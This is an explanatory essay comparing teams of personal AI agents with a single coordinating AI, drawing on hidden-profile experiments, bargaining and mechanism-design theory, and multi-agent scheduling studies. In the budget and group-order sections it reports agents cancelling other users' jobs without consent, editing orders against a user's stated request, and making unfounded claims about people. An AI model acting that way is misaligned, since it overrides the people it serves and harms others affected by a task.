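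A group can fail because the decisive facts never come up or because its members can't put them together. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its opening message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could evidently reason about the facts once they had them. Instructing agents to share all their information helped much less. On three tasks, it raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23.3% to 46.7%.

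A small change to the discussion worked almost as well as full disclosure. In two rounds, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Three models that had scored between 4% and 17% reached 73% to 80%, although nobody had told them that their information differed. Assigning an agent to disagree was less reliable. One dissenter in a group of four roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% on the same tasks.

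A central AI that receives everyone's complete files has the benefit of full disclosure from the start. A central AI that has to ask for information may not, because it can't ask about a supply truck unless it already suspects that one matters. In that case, its advantage over a well-run conversation between agents is much smaller than the gap between 30% and 81%.

Larger groups have more information to combine, but they also have more trouble combining it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though they had only a few tasks for most group sizes. Engelland (2026), in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, describes a related experiment by Hidenori Tanaka and Liza Pavlova of NTT Research. Each agent saw a small piece of a country's flag and talked with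 others to work out which flag it was. Accuracy rose with group size up to about 16 agents and then fell. When 64 agents tried to identify the French flag, one group insisted it was France's and another insisted it was Peru's. Pavlova attributes this to each agent hearing from only a few neighbours, which splits a large population into groups that stop listening to one another. These agents failed to agree on any answer, whereas the hidden-profile groups had agreed too early on a wrong one.

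On a team, where nobody gains by lying, it makes sense to train agents to give more weight to new evidence that only one of them reports. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and warns that more trust would help with hidden profiles but do harm in the scout test. A personal agent that deals with other people's agents needs to handle both situations.

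### When several agents beat one

Like experimenters who set up hidden-profile tasks, developers scatter information on purpose when they divide one job among several agents, because the agents can then work in parallel and check one another. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps by comparing single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models, six sets of tasks and the same total computing budget for teams and single agents. In the first kind of team, a lead agent handed out the work and checked it. In the second, the agents debated directly. The third combined these two methods, and in the fourth the agents worked alone until a last step joined their results.

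On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded on 34.9% of tasks and a team with a lead on 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the lead then combined their findings. In a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages about these steps. Across all tasks, a team with a lead took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

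Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve while the overhead of exchanging messages stays the same, and the rule held in 94% of cases on two sets of tasks. The exact figure is less certain because it comes from dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones will pass 45% on more tasks.

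These teams worked for one user, and a single agent could have used all the same tools. The results therefore apply more directly to how a central AI should organise its own work than to teams whose agents serve different users and start with different information.

Later tests at Anthropic also suggest that teams do best when their members depend little on one another. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, using a shared forum to divide up the work. When they ran Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the flaws the larger group found were outside the code assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. They had only 12 flaws in common, so running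 both was more useful than one would guess from the totals.

Writing a computer game together went less well, because each agent's code had to fit with the others'. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared program, respectively, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also working a lot on shared files. All the games were bad, and putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference.

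## Bargaining and truth-telling when each side hides what it wants

The bicycle shop's two agents needed only one extra message, because neither gained by lying. Ana and Ben can each gain by lying under the rule that sets the price midway between their stated numbers, though they risk losing the sale. A central AI can improve on two haggling agents only if some other rule would make people more honest, or would lose less from failed sales when they lie.

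### How far Ana and Ben would misreport

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied bargaining by sealed offers, including the midpoint rule. Suppose Ana's value could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and so could Ben's. Both know this, but neither knows the other's number. Write the values in hundreds, c for the seller and v for the buyer, so that c = 0.40 and v = 0.60. There is then an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, in which

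the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

Ben therefore bids 48.33 and Ana asks 51.67. The sale fails and they lose the 20, though neither of them did anything unreasonable.

Ben has no reason to bid higher if Ana follows her formula. Her price is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 25 and 91.67, so the chance that it falls within any given interval of 1 in that range is 1.5%. Raising his bid by 1 would therefore give Ben a 1.5% chance of an extra purchase, on which he would gain about 11.67. But he would also pay 0.50 more in the 35% of cases in which he would have bought the bicycle anyway. The expected gain and the expected loss are both about 0.175, so they cancel.

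Under the two formulas, the sale goes ahead only if v − c is at least 1/4, or 25 in Ana's money. The average gain is then 9/64 (14.06 in Ana's money), about 84% of the 1/6 (16.67) that an all-knowing AI would achieve. Ana and Ben would miss 44% of all worthwhile sales but only 16% of the gains, because the sales they miss are the least valuable.

The same auction also has worse equilibria. For instance, both sides might accept only a price of 50, so they trade only when Ana's value is below 50 and Ben's is above it. They would then trade if their values were 40 and 60 but not if they were 55 and 95, and the average gain falls to 12.50. Both could also name prices so extreme that they never trade. So 84% is what ideal bargainers can reach, and actual AI agents may do better or worse in any particular deal.

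### Turning a negotiation into a questionnaire

A central AI might try a different rule. There are endlessly many, including rules with rounds of offers, deadlines or fees, but the *revelation principle* means nobody has to check them one by one.

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting. In the strict version, honesty is best whatever the others report. In the weaker, Bayesian version, honesty is best on average as long as the others are honest. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining game has the same outcomes as some incentive-compatible mechanism in which people just state their values.

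Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain how to build a mechanism that gives neither side a reason to lie. Someone asks the buyer and the seller for their values in confidence, works out what each would have done in the original game, and does it for them. If Ana tells a central AI that her value is 40, it enters an asking price of 51.67. She has no reason to claim 50, because the AI would then enter 58.33, and if that price were better for her, she would have asked for it herself in the auction.

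Honest answers do not bring back the lost sales. The AI now does the misreporting on everybody's behalf, and a pair at 40 and 60 still makes no deal. The principle does let economists find the best possible rule by searching only among questionnaires. Any limit on what honest questionnaires can achieve also applies to every form of haggling between personal agents. Haggling may still be useful because, as Nisan points out in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a procedure with several rounds can require much less communication than one that asks for everything at the start.

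### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object. Each side knows only its own value, and the two values are independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to the other. Each value can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap. Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in money. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that under these conditions no mechanism can do all of the following:

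- make honesty each side's best policy, at least on average
- leave each side, once it knows its own value, with no expected loss from taking part
- work without money from outside
- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more, and only then

The reason is that neither side can be allowed to gain by lying. Suppose the mechanism makes every worthwhile sale. Ben, who values the bicycle at 60, could claim to value it at 59. He would then pay what a buyer at 59 pays, and would lose the bicycle only if Ana's value lay between 59 and 60. To keep him honest, the mechanism must leave a buyer at 60 slightly better off than a buyer at 59, who must be slightly better off than a buyer at 58, and so on down to 0. Added up, these steps give Ben on average the entire gain from the sale, as if he had paid Ana only what the bicycle was worth to her. The same argument, run from 100 downwards, gives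 Ana the entire gain as well. Together they must receive twice the gain that the sale produces, so the mechanism has to make up the difference.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the smallest subsidy that would close the gap. If F(t) is the probability that the seller's value is below t, and G(t) the same for the buyer, it is

∫ (1 − G(t)) F(t) dt,

taken from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. With both values anywhere from 0 to 1, this is 1/6, exactly as much as the trade is worth on average. Without a subsidy, no rule can beat the 84% from the midpoint auction in this example.

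The conditions matter. If a seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and a buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale, and nobody gains by lying. This exception disappears once the values in between have even a small probability. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can also trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if what they would pay depends strongly enough on their wealth. They consider realistic degrees of both sufficient in many cases. This seems more likely to help people selling a house than people selling a bicycle.

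### A central AI that has to ask

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, the two sides report their values to a coordinator, who decides whether the object changes hands and at what price. A central AI that has to ask for those values plays the same role, so the theorem limits it just as it limits two haggling agents. A more intelligent AI would face the same limit, because the proof doesn't depend on anyone calculating badly. An AI that already knew both values would achieve an average gain from trade of 16.67, compared with at most 14.06 for either the AI that has to ask or the haggling agents.

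The theorem does not apply to what an AI learns without asking, and even partial knowledge can be enough. Suppose a central AI is sure from its reading that Ana's value lies between 30 and 45 and Ben's between 50 and 70. The ranges no longer overlap, so the AI can announce a price of 47 and both will accept, whatever their exact values. A personal agent is less able to do this because it has only its own principal's data. But if Ben finds out that the AI bases its estimate on his messages, he may start telling friends that he can't go above 45, just as he might if the AI asked him directly.

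A central AI also has to stick to its rule. Suppose Ana and Ben honestly report 40 and 60 under the best rule available. The AI can see a gain of 20, but it must refuse the sale because the gap is less than 25. If it sold the bicycle anyway, people would learn to expect this and go back to misreporting. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) mentions a similar objection by the economist Peter Cramton, who doubted that traders could commit to forgoing gains they knew existed. That commitment might be especially hard for an AI trained to be helpful.

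The AI's objective matters as well. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker would maximize his profit if buyer and seller could trade only through him. With the same values, he allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50. If the seller's value is 20 and the buyer's is 90, he buys at 40, sells at 70 and keeps 30. An AI provider that made its money this way would block trades worth half of the possible gains and keep half of the rest.

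| Rule | When the sale goes ahead | Average total gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-knowing AI | Ben's value is higher | 16.67 | 100% |
| Midpoint auction, best equilibrium | Ben's value is higher by at least 25 | 14.06 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50 | Ana is below 50 and Ben above it | 12.50 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | Ben's value is higher by at least 50 | 8.33, of which the broker keeps 4.17 | 50% |

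### Paying people to be honest

Honesty and efficiency become compatible if somebody supplies the missing money. The method goes back to William Vickrey's auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Ben bids 60 and the next bidder bids 52. Ben pays 52, and he would have paid the same after bidding 55 or 80. Bidding below 52 would only have lost him the bicycle. His bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays, so he can't do better than bid his true value, whatever the others bid.

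*Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payments extend this to any choice with money. The mechanism picks the option with the highest total reported value and, in the usual version, charges each person for the loss that their presence causes the others. For Ana and Ben, Nisan gives a version in which nobody pays unless there is a sale. If there is one, Ben pays the 40 that Ana stated, and Ana receives the 60 that Ben stated. Both are honest and every worthwhile sale goes ahead, but an outsider has to supply the missing 20. The average deficit is 16.67, which equals the subsidy that the theorem requires.

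Shared purchases run into a similar shortfall. Suppose a dishwasher costs 300 and three flatmates value it at 150, 120 and 80. Together they value it at 350, so they should buy it. Under the VCG rule, each pays the part of the cost that the other two's combined values do not cover, which comes to 100, 70 and 30. These payments total 200, which is 100 less than the dishwasher costs.

A provider might raise the money through membership fees. If Ana and Ben each pay 8.33 before they know what the bicycle is worth to them, the fees cover the average deficit. Each can then expect a net gain of 8.33, compared with 7.03 from the midpoint auction. Somebody who already knows that her bicycle is worth 90 to her would refuse, because she can expect to gain only 0.50 from trading, which is less than the fee. The arrangement works only if people join before they know their values and can't opt out of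 individual trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier mechanisms by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that balance the budget without outside money, but some people who know their own values would rather stay out of those too.

A central AI could run such a scheme easily, since it already receives all the reports. Personal agents could use it too if they all reported to one program that also handled the money. But VCG's payments don't protect against two people who lie together, which matters more when agents can talk to each other. If Ana reports 0 and Ben reports 100, he pays nothing, she receives 100, and the fund covers it all. The mechanism must also find the truly best option, and for a garage with 20 things in it, that may take a million values from each person.

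### More buyers and sellers

Competition reduces misreporting without a subsidy. Satterthwaite and Williams studied a market with m sellers, who each have one identical item, and m buyers, who each want one. Each seller submits an asking price, each buyer submits a bid, and trades happen at the highest price at which supply equals demand. Under this rule no seller can affect the price at which she sells, so sellers report honestly. A buyer can affect the price he pays only if his own bid sets it.

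With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, there is an equilibrium in which each buyer bids m/(m + 1) of his value. Facing a single seller, Ben would bid 30. He would bid 40 with two traders on each side, 51.43 with six and 54.55 with ten. The loss from misreporting falls even faster:

| Traders on each side | Loss in this auction | Loss under the best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 5.6% |
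| 6 | 0.75% | 0.69% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 0.25% |

The best possible rule depends on the exact probabilities of the traders' values. The auction works the same way whatever those probabilities are, and traders give up little by using it. A fixed price makes everybody honest, but it still loses 16% with six traders on each side, because it picks at random among the people who are willing to trade.

*Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) extended the analysis to auctions in which both sides can influence the price. According to the working-paper version (Rustichini, 1992), as the number of traders m grows, misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the loss in proportion to 1/m², so doubling the number of traders cuts the loss to about a quarter. In a large market, a personal agent that tells the truth therefore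 loses its principal almost nothing, and it doesn't need to be a clever bargainer.

These results assume identical items and independent values, but used bicycles differ in size and wear, and only a few colleagues can take over a particular Friday shift. They also require all the traders to meet in one market. If a hundred pairs of personal agents haggle separately, they face a hundred two-person problems. A central AI brings everyone together automatically, but personal agents can get the same benefit by submitting bids to a common exchange, and they can keep working for their own principals.

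### Bets on other people's answers

The theorem assumes that one person's value doesn't help predict another's. In practice, two people who want the same bicycle often want it for the same reasons, so their values are related. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) shows that, under certain conditions, a seller can use this relationship to earn as much on average as if she knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

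A seller can discourage lying by attaching a bet to each bidder's answer. Suppose Ben and another bidder, Cleo, each value Ana's bicycle at either 40 or 60, and their values match 80% of the time. Ana wants the winner to pay the full value they stated, which tempts a bidder who values the bicycle at 60 to say 40. So if Ben says 40, he also receives 10 if Cleo says 40 and pays 40 if Cleo says 60. If Ben's value really is 40, this bet is fair, since on average he wins 10 four times out of five and loses 40 once. If his value is 60, Cleo's probably is too, and the bet costs him 30 on average. Lying could gain him at most 20, so he tells the truth.

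Ben doesn't benefit from being honest here, because Ana gets the entire gain. A central AI that served everybody could offer the same kind of bet and share the proceeds. It would also be well placed to estimate how people's values are related, since it sees many people's requests. Personal agents could accept such bets for their principals, but someone with those statistics would have to set the terms.

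The bets become large when the two values are only weakly connected. If they match only 55% of the time, Ben would have to risk 110 over a bicycle worth 60 at most, and anybody who dislikes risk or doesn't have the money would refuse. The designer also has to know what the bidders know. Yamashita, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, found that if bidders may have gathered extra information, the seller can't count on collecting the full value of the object. Vickrey's auction then guarantees her the most revenue among the mechanisms that always give the object to the person who values it most. It seems more realistic to assume that bidders may have extra information when their agents can look things up in seconds.

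### Evidence that the other side can check

People can also back up their statements with proof, instead of being rewarded for honesty. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that may hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may keep quiet. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller leaves off the label, they conclude that the box is empty. So the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the result independently.

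The argument holds only if disclosure is free and buyers know that the seller has the information, according to lecture slides from Duke University (2025). If Ana may never have had the brakes checked, her silence about them proves little. Evidence can also be selective. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who can run extra tests in private and reveal only the results he likes. Ana's agent could order ten valuations of the bicycle and show Ben only the highest, and Ben's agent would have to guess how many were left out.

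Disclosure works better for a bicycle's condition than for the most Ben would pay. If he proves that his limit is 60, Ana can ask for 60, and he gains nothing from the sale. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases of this kind, in which the informed side doesn't want the other side to know everything. Being able to disclose evidence can even leave the informed side worse off than having none, because the other side may draw conclusions from its silence.

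Even a true statement may serve mainly to steer the listener. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a small example in which a cautious player always chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. The other player truthfully commits to a reply that makes one move look safer. The cautious player switches to that move, which raises the other player's payoff from 2 to 3.

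A central AI that can read original records can easily check what each side claims, but it sees the whole record. Personal agents can exchange documents directly, or use cryptography to prove some facts without showing the document.

### Disclosure on conditions

Ben might reveal his limit if he could be sure how Ana's agent would use it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) develops this idea for agents that can inspect each other's programs. Its example is a dispute over territory. One country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but they would also see where it is vulnerable to a surprise attack. It therefore refuses, and the two countries fight.

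Conditional disclosure solves this by letting each side reveal information only in return for a commitment. Ben's agent reveals his 60 only if the program of Ana's agent commits her to revealing her own value and accepting the midpoint of the two. Otherwise, Ben's agent keeps the number private and leaves the negotiation. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can support any feasible result in which each side does at least as well as it would if the others punished it as severely as they could. That includes every efficient result, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit no longer applies.

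Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait forever. To prevent this, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program to check that it would cooperate in return. A shared random signal ensures that the chain of simulations ends. This method still lets a program gain by cheating, but by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 1%.

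The scheme is designed for separate agents and needs no central decision-maker, which makes it the most promising of these methods for personal agents. It is also the most demanding, and DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough to use it. An agent that reveals its program may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the program and the private information separate, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on too much. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible.

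The proof assumes that nobody can disclose a false value, but a personal agent can do so unknowingly, because it knows only what its principal has told it. Suppose Ben falsely tells his agent that his limit is 48. Even if the agent opens its entire memory to Ana's agent, the inspection can show only that Ben's agent is reporting honestly, not whether Ben told it the truth.

### Choices without money

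Colleagues choosing a meeting day don't usually pay each other, so they can't use methods that rely on payments. Suppose two of them want Wednesday, two want Friday, and Ben wants Monday but prefers Wednesday to Friday. The day with the most votes wins, and Friday wins ties. If Ben votes for Monday, the meeting is on Friday, so he does better by pretending to want Wednesday, which then wins.

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* shows that a better voting rule won't solve this problem. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only rule under which nobody can ever gain by misreporting is one that always picks the same person's favourite. As Nisan explains, the revelation principle extends this result to indirect procedures, so personal agents can't avoid the problem by exchanging proposals instead of votes.

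With only two options, no one gains by lying in a majority vote. With more options, a rule can still remove the incentive to lie if preferences follow a known pattern. For example, suppose flatmates are choosing a temperature, and each likes a setting less the further it is from their favourite. They can take the middle of the stated favourites. If these are 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the person who wants 23 gains nothing by saying 30, because the middle is still 20. Both a central AI and a group of personal agents can apply such rules.

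A central AI that reads everybody's calendar can see that Ben is free on Friday without asking him. It can't see how much he would dislike a meeting then, and he can always block out the afternoon with an invented appointment. Among people, this kind of deception is limited partly because few voters know enough about what the others want to tell when a false vote would help them. Agents that are good at predicting one another could find these opportunities much more often.

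## Shared resources: one agent for everyone against one agent each

Ana and Ben lost sales because each hid a number from the other. People who share a road, a budget or a calendar can lose out even when nobody hides anything, because each person's choice slows down or crowds out the others.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the standard example in 1920. Commuters can drive to the station on a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road's travel time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour when half of them do and an hour when all of them do. Suppose each driver has a personal agent that picks the faster road. The narrow road is never slower, so all the agents choose it, and every trip takes an hour.

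An AI that planned all the trips could send only a share x of the drivers down the narrow road. The average time in hours would then be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers would arrive in 30 minutes, and the other half would take an hour, as before. The *price of anarchy* is the average cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest average cost that a planner could achieve. On Pigou's roads it is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3.

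*Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio for any road network in which travel times rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of the total. When the users are separate players who each add noticeably to the load, the ratio can reach 5/2. Suppose three agents each own two machines, A and B, and each has one job to run. A job must use either both of its owner's machines or three of the others' machines, which are both of their A machines and one of their B machines, with a different B for each agent. Every machine takes one hour per job on it, and a job's total time is the sum over its machines. If all three agents use their own machines, each job takes 2 hours. If all three use the others' machines, each job takes 5 hours, and no agent can do better by switching alone, because its own A would then have three jobs and its own B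 two, which also adds up to 5 hours.

These agents are stuck in a bad equilibrium, but a good one exists, so a few messages would be enough to move them to it. According to *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026), the worst ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.577 if the players reach the best available equilibrium. On Pigou's roads, messages alone wouldn't help, since any driver who agreed to take the wide road would gain by breaking the agreement. A toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time would help, because the two roads would then be equally attractive when half the drivers used each, and personal agents would split evenly between them. A central AI wouldn't need the toll, but it would have to decide who gets the faster narrow road, and if it favoured people in a hurry, more people would say they were in a hurry.

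A similar limit applies to a resource that can be divided, such as computing time. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a market in which agents bid for shares and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. Even if all of them bid selfishly, they achieve at least three quarters of the best possible total value. That loss is modest compared with the loss when researchers gave AI agents a real queue of jobs and a budget to share.

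### A budget that runs out overnight

Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator with separate agents in 77 scenarios across four environments. They used up to five models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Besides the coordinator and the peer-to-peer team, they tested a *silent team*, in which every user has an agent but the agents can't message one another.

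In 25 of the scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens. In one, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs supply the evidence for an executive review on Monday. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine checks, and Rosa says her large two-stage job can wait until Friday. All of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's would fit within the budget, using about 99 million tokens.

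But every job starts automatically within the first 25 minutes. If nobody intervened, the jobs would use up the budget in a little over five hours, but most of them need fifteen hours to finish. So somebody has to cancel or pause jobs early, and any agent can cancel or pause any job.

Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the finished jobs as a share of the value of the best possible plan. With Opus 5, the coordinator averaged 64%, the peer-to-peer team 30% and the silent team 7%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. The researchers had to assign values to the jobs, but when they tried other values that kept the same order of priority, the coordinator still won in nearly the same number of scenarios. Although it saw every request, the coordinator lost more than a third of the achievable value with Opus 5 and about two thirds with Sonnet 5.

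Much of the teams' loss came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. In 96% of the runs with 16 GPT-5.6-terra agents, no agent attempted anything in the last third of the night. Larger teams scored lower, and a statistical analysis linked this to low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished.

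This kind of failure can't occur in Pigou's model, where every driver reaches the station and the only loss comes from too many drivers choosing the same road. In the budget test, more selfish agents might have done better. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This makes sense because cancelling a job that will never finish saves tokens, whoever cancels it. But a researcher may still object to a colleague's agent deleting her jobs, even if the total score went up.

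### A release, a clinic and a group dinner

In a related environment, four users each want a software fix included in a release. Their agents share one or two testing machines, and the queue is first come, first served. In the tightest scenario, the fixes need 130 minutes of testing, but only 105 minutes remain. Averaged over three scenarios, the coordinator got 92% of the best plan's value into the release with Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5, while the peer-to-peer teams got 81% and 78%.

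In the tightest scenario, both the teams' and the coordinator's notes included an instruction to get the most valuable set of fixes in and let the least critical one slip. Across the three scenarios, the coordinator merged the more valuable of two fixes first in 97% to 100% of pairs. The teams did so in 19% to 49%, which is no better than merging in random order.

The fully booked clinic separates the effect of scattered information from the other difficulties. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin needs a blood test today because a dentist has just put him on an antibiotic that interacts with it. In the version with assembled facts, he rings and explains all this. In the scattered version, he only asks to move next week's routine test, and an hour later his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions her father's antibiotic in passing. A run succeeds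 for an urgent patient if an agent books the patient in time and rebooks whoever lost the slot.

| Model | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
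| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For GPT-5.6-sol, scattering the facts widened the gap from 4 points to almost 36, which resembles the hidden-profile results. For Opus 5, the gap was large in both versions, and scattering the facts made little difference. In 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end of the morning but still didn't get the patient booked in time. Opus 5 agents often chose a later day instead of moving somebody's routine appointment. Sonnet 5 teams had more trouble bringing the facts together, since a single agent held all of them at some point in only 47% of their missed cases.

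Letting agents message each other didn't help much either. Silent teams did at least as well as peer-to-peer teams with every model except GPT-5.6-terra. With Opus 5, silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and peer-to-peer teams 69.5%. All the agents could read and write notes on the patients' records, so they could share facts without sending messages.

These scores are a poor guide to how often a single agent would fail in a real clinic, because the researchers screened the scenarios to make sure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could reach 80% success. The screening also excluded any cases that a coordinator finds hard but a team might find easier.

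In the last environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people order a meal together under a spending cap or book shared lodging, and the score depends on whether the group honours one person's request. For example, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks in his notes that the group not spend its budget on the expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes will do. An order that follows this request costs $91.90, just under the $92 cap. Across 25 such scenarios, the coordinator honoured the request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5. The peer-to-peer teams did so in 44% and 37%, respectively.

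Across four models, the teams had sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in one. But that agent had the request in its context at checkout in only 47% to 67% of those runs. The experimenters' system delivers a message when the recipient finishes what it is doing, so an agent could place the order before the request reached it. Teams honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had read it and 19% to 36% of the time when it had not.

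The poor timing comes from how messages travel between the agents. Unlike the loss on Pigou's roads, it could be fixed without changing whom any agent works for. Timing can't explain the whole gap, though, because teams that had read the request still did worse than the coordinator. In 65% to 77% of team runs, some agent edited the order contrary to the request, for instance by adding a dish its user had declined. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made an unfounded claim about a person. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models that ran these teams, identified these claims, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones. The researchers could not show that either behaviour caused the low scores.

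Separate agents also use more tokens. Running 74 of the scenarios once with an Opus 5 peer-to-peer team takes about 3.4 billion of the roughly 5.4 billion tokens needed for all the arrangements together.

### Remedies, and who received them

Paliskara and colleagues then tried to fix the teams' performance, and in three of the four environments the teams then outperformed the coordinator. The table gives Opus 5's results before the slash and Sonnet 5's after it.

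| Environment | Remedy | Team before | Team after | Coordinator, without the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Team lead told to rank jobs by value | 30% / 12% | Above the coordinator with 4 and 8 users, but not with 16 | 64% / 32% |
| Software release | Team lead, an order of priority, and a rule that drops the last fix | 81% / 78% | 97% / 97% | 92% / 93% |
| Clinic | Three booking instructions | 70.5% / 65.3% | 95.3% / 91.8% | 84.3% / 74.2% |
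| Group order | House rules on editing and checkout | 44% / 37% | 58% / 61% | 88% / 75% |

For the computing budget, every version with a team lead beat the team without one, even when the lead could only give advice. The researchers conclude that no agent in a leaderless team takes responsibility for setting priorities.

However, adding a lead without further guidance cut the score in the tightest release scenario, from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. Without a lead, telling the agents the release manager's order of priority raised the score to 97% with Opus 5. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% with the order alone, but 95% when they also had to drop the last fix. The researchers ran each version only about five times per scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain.

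In the clinic, the instructions told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on facts about a patient that came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. They raised the teams' success rate by about 25 points without changing who held which facts. Most of the loss in the clinic was therefore avoidable even with separate agents.

In each of these comparisons, the coordinator received different instructions from the agents it was compared with. It didn't get the three booking rules in the clinic or the manager's order for the release. The difference is clearest in the computing budget. The team lead's brief said to put tokens "where it does the most good per token", not to aim for equal shares, and to settle on a plan within fifteen minutes. The coordinator's brief ended with "Do your best for everyone". An agent could reasonably read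 that as a request to give everyone something, which is a bad plan when half-finished jobs are worth nothing.

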